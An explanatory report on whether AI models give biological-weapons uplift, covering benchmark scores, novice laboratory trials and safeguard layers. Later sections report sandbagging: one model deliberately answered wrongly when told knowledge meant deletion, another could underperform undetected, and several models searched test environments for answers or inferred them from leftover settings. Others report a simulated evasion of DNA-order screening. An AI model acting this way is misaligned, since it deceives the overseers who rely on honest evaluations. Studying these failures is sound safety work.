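# AI models and biological weapons: the evidence on uplift and the 2026 turn to operational controls

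## What is the worry, and what counts as uplift?

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain published biology, help plan an experiment and suggest why one went wrong. The same help could serve someone who wants to make a biological weapon. In 2023 a US executive order called for tests of whether AI lowers the barriers to biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that by 2025 several large developers were releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop such weapons. In 2026 several developers said that training a model to behave well is not enough without controls on who uses it and what materials people can buy.

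### Biological weapons and dual use

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or plants. *Biological weapons*, an introduction from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), says that such a weapon generally has two parts, a weaponized agent and a delivery mechanism. A dangerous microbe in a dish is therefore not yet a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological weapons, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* puts its membership at 189 states.

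PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* explains that biological material has both peaceful and hostile uses, so no purely scientific definition of prohibited items is possible. Governments instead rely on indicative lists for trade controls. Knowledge or work that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is usually called dual use. This creates a problem for AI developers, because a question about how a virus infects cells may come from someone working on a vaccine. Refusing every such question would hinder people who treat and prevent disease.

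Scientists and policy specialists who signed the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* expect AI to bring new vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks. They also see two dangers. AI may make it easier for people who could not otherwise make a weapon to do so, and it may increase the worst possible harm by helping capable people design something worse than nature has produced.

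### Why the work has been hard

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme on record. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts its staff at 65,000. Much of the programme's later work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of institutes and factories. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive written protocols for a weapon designed at a Russian institute, but still took five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the Russian designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing.

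In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek describes the Japanese doomsday cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive known to have been run by a non-state group, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary whose team interviewed former members, found that the chief biologist had trained in the wrong branch of microbiology and that leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of Danzig's findings, reports that the group shelved its work several times for fear of the police, even though policing was lax.

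Both cases involve tacit skill, which people learn by doing and often cannot put into words. Some of it belongs to a person, some to a team that has worked together, and some to how an organisation arranges its work, so one recruit or document carries only part of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, from both state and terrorist programmes, that secrecy also slows the spread of knowledge inside a covert programme, because the programme has to restrict who talks to whom. In the later article on AI, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a beginner cannot tell a sound instruction from a faulty one, and that even faultless instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions.

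Other analysts think this barrier is overstated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses. They use these cases to identify elements of technical success that a language model can describe in words. The Norwegian case is weaker support for biology than for chemistry because, as Danzig argued, a trained person can follow a chemical recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". But the Soviet plant does not settle the matter either, because its staff had documents but could not ask them what had just gone wrong. Only an experiment can show whether a model is more like the written protocol or the visiting expert.

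### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the ordinary alternative, usually the internet. Let *p*₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed with the alternative. Stating uplift requires both the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, which is the gain in percentage points, and the ratio, *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀, which is how many times as likely people are to succeed with the model.

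Ratios of success rates can mislead if what matters is the number of people who succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of people complete a task using the internet and 4% complete it with a model. The ratio is four, but the gain is three percentage points, or 30 extra successes per 1,000 people who try. On another task, success might rise from 40% to 60%. The ratio is only 1.5, but the gain is 20 points, or 200 extra successes per 1,000.

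The chance of an attack also depends on how many people try, whether they can get materials and a place to work, and whether they manage everything else the project demands. Suppose the task above is one of three independent steps, and the person has a 10% chance of completing each of the other two. The model's help then raises the chance of completing all three from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. The ratio is still four, but the gain has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 0.03. If the person cannot complete one of the other steps at all, the overall chance stays at zero despite the uplift. If the model also quadruples the chance of completing a second step, the overall ratio becomes sixteen.

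Evaluators therefore want to know where the bottleneck lies. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is the programme of a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It states that inferring a change in risk requires a particular kind of actor, a path to harm, and evidence that the model removes or weakens an obstacle on that path. A higher score on a knowledge test may mean little if the actor still lacks materials or a working laboratory.

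Rare successes also make the ratio hard to estimate. In a trial with 50 people in each group and the same invented rates of 1% and 4%, there is about a 60% chance that nobody in the internet group succeeds, which leaves the ratio undefined because its denominator is zero. A trial of that size could easily find "no significant difference" even if the true success rates differed fourfold.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two ways to define "the ordinary alternative". Some developers compare their models with the online resources of a fixed past year, and others with whatever is publicly available now. If ordinary tools improve until 3% of people succeed without the model and 4% succeed with it, the ratio of success rates is only about 1.3, even though more people can do the task than before. Using a fixed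 year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time. The Forum leaves the choice open.

Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. RAND, a US research organisation, has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which does not take human performance into account. A rise in a model's score does not establish that people using it do better.

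### Skills, people and threats

Knowledge and hands-on skill require different tests. Evaluators can test knowledge with a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) or by asking experts to grade a written plan. They can test skill only in a wet lab, where people handle physical materials and experiments fail for reasons that written questions don't anticipate. These trials are slow and expensive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited staff with no wet-lab experience because they thought skill was often the main barrier for untrained people.

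A realistic study of weapons work could breach national security laws or the Convention, and publishing the results could spread dangerous information. Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks that resemble the dangerous procedure, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The less a proxy resembles the real procedure, the less its results show about weapons work, and for security reasons outsiders often cannot judge how close the resemblance is.

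Uplift also depends on the user's training. A novice, someone with little or no laboratory training in biology, may gain a great deal of knowledge and still be unable to use it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that trained people ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and that in their own specialism they are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with failures than a new ability. A state programme starts from a high base, so its relative gain may be small, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced laboratories are ready to use it. A trial with novices is weak evidence about such a team. Testing trained people requires scarce participants and a harder task, because a task they can already complete with the internet leaves no room for improvement.

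Most developers' policies nevertheless focus first on novices. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members fully agreed only on the need to measure help for low-skilled actors. This makes some sense, since there are far more novices than virologists, but it means the best-studied question is not mainly about the people closest to being able to act.

Evaluators can score how much of the work on a known threat a model gets right by checking it against published science, but a new threat has no published answers to check against. The Frontier Model Forum separates benchmarks from red-team exercises, in which people probe a model interactively for dangerous abilities. Its guidance on thresholds recommends red-team exercises with biosafety experts for judging a model's ideas. These judgements are slower and less repeatable than benchmark scores, and experts may disagree about whether an untried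 design would work. As of September 2026, no published study had taken a novel human pathogen from AI design through to laboratory confirmation, as Chan and colleagues note. The evidence on raising the ceiling therefore comes largely from studies of partial steps.

These tests also differ in what they measure. A capability test estimates what a model can do, an uplift study estimates what people can do with it, and a safeguard test checks whether particular controls stop harmful help. A model that does well on a safeguard test may still have the knowledge behind the controls. As NTI notes, none of the three directly measures biological risk.

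### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers and governments can try to reduce the risk inside the model, around it, or in the wider world. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls these the model, system and societal levels. It also sorts safeguards by function into five groups, which correspond fairly closely to the three levels.

Developers can build safeguards into the model itself in two ways. One is to limit its capability, by removing hazardous material from the training data or trying to make a finished model "unlearn" it. The other is alignment, which here means training that shapes what the model is disposed to do, including which requests it refuses. Refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Limiting capability aims to remove it, but that knowledge is often dual use, since vaccine researchers need many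 of the same facts that a weapon-maker would want.

The operational controls around the model include detection and intervention, and access control. Detection and intervention involve monitoring accounts over time and filtering requests and answers, including with classifiers (separate AI systems that flag or block restricted content). Access control limits who may use which capabilities, for instance through identity checks or a staged release that begins with vetted researchers. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that the safety frameworks of all its member companies included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. It still listed user identity verification as experimental or only proposed.

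The last group consists of measures that an AI company cannot run itself, though it can share information about threats with those who do. Sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA can check what a customer orders and who the customer is, a practice known as synthesis screening. Laboratories can vet staff who handle dangerous material, and states can control exports. Ouagrham-Gormley would put much of the effort into these measures, arguing that export controls force a covert programme to combine ill-matched equipment from many sources, which exposes its lack of skill.

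The Forum's main argument for combining levels is that every safeguard fails sometimes, and the failures should not coincide. In another invented example, three layers that each miss one harmful attempt in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if the same trick defeated all three. Two filters that miss the same attempts therefore protect less than a filter and a check at the DNA seller, which look at different things.

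One company's safeguards also become less effective over time. As training gets cheaper, other developers can build equally capable models without the same safeguards, while the company's refusals and identity checks apply only to its own models. The Frontier Model Forum regards societal safeguards as especially critical in that case, because a person who gets advice from an unguarded model still needs physical materials.

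## What can the models do in biology on their own?

By 2026 the leading general-purpose models outscored most specialists on written tests of laboratory biology, and AI agents could run some biological software with little help. The models did less well when OpenAI asked them to predict the results of unpublished experiments. In all of these tests the models worked without a human partner.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

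SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. Test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. PhD-level virologists, including doctoral candidates, wrote and peer-reviewed the questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September. The questions cover methods and troubleshooting that may have dual-use relevance. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's open-weight model Beam with 12 others, says the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

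All-or-nothing marking gives low scores even to people who know a good deal. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, their chance of getting a question with *n* statements completely right is *q*ⁿ. With six statements, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly gets 23% of questions right, while someone who judges 91% correctly gets 57%. Random guessing would succeed once in 64 tries. A large gap between two VCT scores can therefore come from a smaller gap in knowledge.

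The 36 virology experts SecureBio recruited to set the human baseline scored 22.1% on average. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts taking tests of this format had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question, which they had not seen before, and could use any resource, including the internet, except language models and colleagues. A virologist with a failing experiment would normally ask colleagues for help.

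*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts, or 34 of 36. The result is good evidence that o3 could diagnose a described problem better than most specialists working alone under a time limit. It is weaker evidence of how o3 would handle problems that nobody has described yet, because the question writer has already decided which details matter and put the right answers among the options.

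Scores from different versions of the test are not interchangeable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio and gave an average human score of 40%. The Astra card used 322 questions and gave an average expert score of 22.1%. SecureBio's July 2026 revision has 279 questions, and experts scored 21.1% on the 107 that need no image.

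### How far scores have risen

The best VCT score rose more than fourfold among models released between November 2022 and April 2025, according to a comparison that *Reasoning4Sciences* summarises. In the same comparison, several models matched experts on the biology questions in two older benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and WMDP (knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction).

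The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar rise on its own questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. Models first passed the institute's expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and had since exceeded it by up to 60%. The web version gives that baseline as 38% for biology, so a 60% relative improvement would mean a score of about 61%. The baseline came from PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", a group that included people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Some of them may have had little recent laboratory experience, so this is a weaker comparison than the one with virologists.

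The institute also tested how well models help with laboratory work. In late 2024, it found the first models that could write experimental protocols judged accurate, and people have since shown that such protocols are feasible in a wet lab. The best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting support. The wet-lab check is stronger evidence than a score on test questions, because a plausible protocol can still fail in the lab. But it shows only that the instructions can work for somebody, not whether a beginner could follow them.

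In 2026 SecureBio and Reflection AI ran the VCT alongside three other tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens of biosecurity concern. World-Class Biology consists of free-form research questions that require rare expertise. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June. The Astra card includes SecureBio's later results.

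| Test | Human reference | Best of 13 open-weight models, from Reflection AI | GPT-5.6 Sol, from SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra, from SecureBio via OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Expert mean 22.1% | 56.4% (text questions only) | About 54% | 57.8% |
| Molecular biology | Expert median below 33% | 59.3% | About 60% | Not given |
| Human pathogens | Expert median below 31% | 61.0% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
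| World-Class Biology | Expert mean below 14% | 47.9% | About 68% | 61.6% |

SecureBio's percentages for Astra leave out questions the model refused, whereas Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong, so small differences between the columns mean little. Even so, the best open-weight models came close to OpenAI's on three of the tests and fell clearly behind only on World-Class Biology. All 13 models beat the human reference on the pathogen test, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Sol scored higher than any individual expert on all four tests, and SecureBio found in April that Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, had done the same.

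A newer model is not always better at biology. Astra set a new high on virology but scored six points below Sol on World-Class Biology, where Sol had scored about nine points above GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's own results for Astra include a weaker one. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions in which someone has introduced a serious error into a published protocol, and the model must explain in its own words how to fix it. Nineteen PhD scientists with laboratory experience supplied the human scores. In the 2025 card, o3 led the field but every model fell below the median expert, at 42%. Astra scored 41.4%, which is still no better than the median. (OpenAI's threshold for this test is 54%, a figure that the 2025 card calls a consensus of experts and the 2026 card calls the 80th percentile.)

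Having to write an answer does not explain the weakness, because Astra also writes its answers on TroubleshootingBench and scored 48.4% there, against 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile. For that test, scientists contributed 52 procedures they had used themselves, with changes that make them hard to find online, and wrote three questions about each. But only 12 experts took the test, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people.

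### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

Troubleshooting questions have known answers. To test whether models can help with something new, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory results and had models predict them. The models cannot have memorised the answers, and the test does not rely on experts' opinions about untried designs.

In one test, Astra received data on 5,000 variants of a viral vector, a carrier used to deliver genes, and ranked 1,100 more by how well they would assemble. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A simple baseline using a freely available protein model reached 0.288, and OpenAI had set 0.600 as the level that would suggest a worrying ability. Astra did no better than the older model, Sol, which had scored 0.529.

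In another test, the models predicted the effects of single changes to a well-studied human protein. The score was *R*², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for. Astra scored 0.40, up from Sol's 0.30 but below the threshold of 0.60. Astra also missed the thresholds on two other tests, on interactions between viruses and their hosts.

Refusals do not explain these low scores. OpenAI repeated the three newest tests with a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual refusals, and it scored about the same, slightly lower on the protein test and slightly higher on the other two. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based the three newest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also proxies, and predicting how a harmless protein behaves is more constrained than designing something from scratch. The results support the narrow conclusion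 that Astra could extract useful patterns from new biological data, but not reliably enough to meet the thresholds that OpenAI and its advisers chose.

OpenAI dropped two older design tests for reasons that show how such tests can go wrong. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one from the name of a setting left in the test environment. The other scored DNA designs against a second AI model's predictions, so a high score could have meant that the tested model had learned to reproduce the second model's mistakes.

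### Agents that run biological software

An AI agent is a model that can plan, use tools and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Many biological tools are AI systems trained on proteins or genomes, and they usually require someone who can prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, argues that an agent could do much of this work for a user without advancing the science. Evaluators who test the agent and the tool separately could therefore miss abilities that the two have together.

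The brief cites a June 2026 study by Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND as evidence that agents can already select and operate several biological tools, at least for initial tasks. It describes coordinating many advanced tools across a whole project as a near-future capability. The AI Security Institute had also found agents with search or code execution increasingly useful for assisting with, or even automating, parts of biological design, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

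SecureBio measures this kind of ability with ReproBAIT, a test in which an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. The score is the share of the original tool's performance that the rebuilt version recovers. Sol averaged 82% in SecureBio's July report. In the comparison published with Astra, which covered six tasks, Astra's helpful-only version scored 83% and Sol 69%. Sol's two scores show how much a result can depend on the set-up. If a tool's paper is public, a score of around 80% weakens the idea that its developers can control its use by withholding the finished version.

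Protein design gave more mixed results. Sol had the best performance SecureBio had seen on every part of a design workflow except the highest-level planning, which it refused to do. Astra was the first model SecureBio tested to design proteins that met the test's computational standard within the time and computing limits. SecureBio's scientists also worked with Sol directly and found it useful to experts on dual-use tasks, but they wrote that people still had to supply judgement and perspective.

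Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models ten routine DNA-design problems, three times each. Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed attempts, or 82%, while three other models passed every time. Eleven of the 13, including Beam, solved each of the ten problems at least once. For a user who can recognise a good answer and try again, the chance of at least one success in several attempts matters more than the average success rate, but a beginner who cannot tell which attempt worked gets less from the same model.

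Astra's helpful-only version set a SecureBio record on a harder simulated task, which was to evade the software that screens DNA orders. However, reviewers were unsure that its best answer would be practical.

The most striking result on agents comes from a very small case study that Luca Righetti, Kamile Lukosiute and James Black published in April 2026 with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to repeat an earlier team's safety test of a biological AI model. Lukosiute succeeded in one weekend in March, and the safeguard the model's developers had built into its training data failed.

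This case shows that a lack of biological training need not stop someone from modifying a specialised biological model. The newsletter treats it as confirmation that coding agents are a major biosecurity risk, but the evidence comes from one person. Lukosiute already knew how to train AI models, which is a large part of this particular task. Nobody attempted the same work without the agent, so the study cannot show how much the agent added. The work also produced only altered software, which is far from a physical organism. The study presents the case as an indication of what agents may soon do unaided.

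Agents still fail at much of the computational work that biologists find hard. *Five Things* also reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved roughly 30% of the "human-difficult" questions in BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of biological data analysis.

### Problems with the scores

A test stops being informative once most models do well on it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that all the publicly described biology benchmarks had saturated rapidly, including those that aim to capture practical skill. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to measure models' help with known threats. On the pathogen test, the five best open-weight models scored within one percentage point of each other. The test has 100 questions and their scores were near 60%, so the choice of questions alone gives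 each score a standard error of about five points, and the models' order is close to meaningless.

Evaluators can write harder questions, but these will still test only what a model can produce on a computer. For example, passing the automatic checks on Reflection AI's DNA-design task does not show that a design would work in a laboratory.

Refusals complicate even the simple question of what a model knows. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *r* the number of refusals and *N* the number of questions. Evaluators can report three different scores:

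- *c* ÷ *N*, which counts a refusal as a wrong answer
- *c* ÷ (*N* − *r*), which ignores the refused questions
- (*c* + *r*) ÷ *N*, which counts a refusal as a correct answer and so gives an upper bound

How refusals are counted can decide whether a model passes a threshold. OpenAI has a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra's published scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers given for safety reasons. Counting those 16 as wrong gives 63%, well below the experts. Excluding them gives 86%, and counting them as correct gives 90%. OpenAI uses the 90% figure, which is the cautious choice for detecting danger, though the model might not have answered all 16 correctly. Testing a helpful-only version measures ability more directly, but outside evaluators can do this only if the developer provides one.

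A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found in tests that Astra could underperform without detection when the testers set it up to evade monitoring. The usual check for sandbagging, reading the model's written reasoning, therefore gives less assurance for Astra than for a model without this ability. The finding does not show that Astra held back on the biology tests, and OpenAI reports no sign that it did.

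Reflection AI tried to provoke sandbagging by telling models that advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. Beam gave wrong answers to hide its knowledge, and a monitoring model detected this with high accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, sandbagged too rarely for Reflection AI to calculate a score. During the DNA-design tests, Beam also searched its environment for files that might contain the expected answers or marking scheme, but found nothing useful.

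Outsiders can check few of these details. Epoch AI calls the methods and results of many company tests very opaque and doubts that the need to protect dangerous information fully explains this. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined what three reports from spring 2025 included and omitted. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available.

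## Does a model help beginners?

Researchers have compared beginners using an AI model with beginners using only the internet, both on computer-based tasks and in the laboratory. Beginners with a model did several times better on difficult biology questions. In the laboratory, any benefit was much smaller, and the largest trial had too few successes to show whether the model helped. These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weaker evidence about current models.

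### The eight-week laboratory trial

The largest public trial of laboratory skills took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The second group had the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without safety classifiers. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended.

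No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

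Together, the five tasks modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), a DNA task and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring liquids and a separate measurement task. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

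The trial's preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur about 76% of the time.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | P value |
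|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| DNA task (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measurement task | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The main result depends on nine people. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change it substantially. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

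### What a trial of this size can detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted lower rates, but still expected 12% and 27%.

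A standard approximation shows what the trial could detect at the rates that actually occurred. Let *p*₀ be the true success rate with the internet, *p*₁ the true rate with a model and *n* the number of people per group. The trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = 2.80 × √([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ *n*)

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With *p*₀ = 0.066 and *n* = 77, *p*₁ is about 0.22, because 0.22 − 0.066 and 2.80 × √((0.0616 + 0.1716) ÷ 77) both equal 0.154. The trial used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and so needs a slightly smaller rise, to about 20%. Models would therefore have had to roughly triple the success rate for the trial to be likely to detect the improvement.

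Hong and colleagues report a similar calculation using odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If models truly doubled the odds, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting it.

The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real effect. If models nearly doubled the number of beginners who finished, a trial like this one would fail to detect the effect about two times in three. The result still counts against a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with a model to 7 points better. The team had planned for a gain of 22 points.

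A much bigger trial could narrow the range. By the same approximation, with a one-sided test, detecting a 1.4-fold rise from a base of 6.6% would take about 1,300 people per group. Choosing tasks that more people can finish would be cheaper.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The evidence that models helped was strongest for cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically took three attempts instead of four.

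There are two reasons to be careful with the result for regular attenders. First, leaving out those who dropped out weakens the protection of random assignment, because different kinds of people may have left each group. Second, the team tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests of treatments with no effect would produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time. The faster times make a real benefit more plausible, though they come from the same people doing the same task.

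The trial also recorded how far people got when they did not finish. The team broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a person who starts well is likely to be ahead at each later step too. A statistical model of the furthest step each person reached put the probability that AI models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

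Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

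The pooled figure uses far more of the data than the count of nine people who finished the core tasks, so it is the better guide to the likely size of the effect. But the team decided on this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. Cubing 1.42 also would not give a reliable estimate of the effect on three tasks in a row, because the tasks overlapped. Nobody could attempt virus production before growing the cells for it.

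### Two pilots with easier tasks

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model. Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. A final test confirmed that three people with o1 and two without it had made the intended product.

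Even the first-attempt gap could easily be luck. If four of the ten people would have finished regardless of which tools they had, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any difference. The Los Alamos team concluded that its procedure was too easy to distinguish the groups well.

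The team also argued that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance at all, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and a detailed record of how they use the model is more valuable. The pilot does include some useful observations of this kind. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. These details suggest where the model's help fails, but they cannot show whether people with a model succeed more often, which a developer deciding on restrictions also needs to know.

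Anthropic had a similar experience in 2024, with models that are now old. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a bottleneck than many people think, though the pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to establish this.

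### Larger gains at a computer

Beginners gained much more from models on work that they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested novices on problems from eight sets of biology-related tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between having several leading models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical training and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each, either with the models or with only the internet. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

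Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, though the study presents it as a ratio of accuracy. The gain is large by either measure, but novices with models still got most of the problems wrong.

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts |
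|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task on DNA | 16.7% | 77.8% | No baseline |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No baseline |

Novices with models beat the expert average on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, on which they scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. But the comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The written results also come from only ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good at using chatbots, since the study included people who had tested language models. The comparison with the internet group is much fairer because both groups had the same time limits.

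Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which models did not help. The researchers suggest this was because they gave both groups the published paper the task was based on. If so, a good part of the benefit on the other sets may come from help in finding the right source. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

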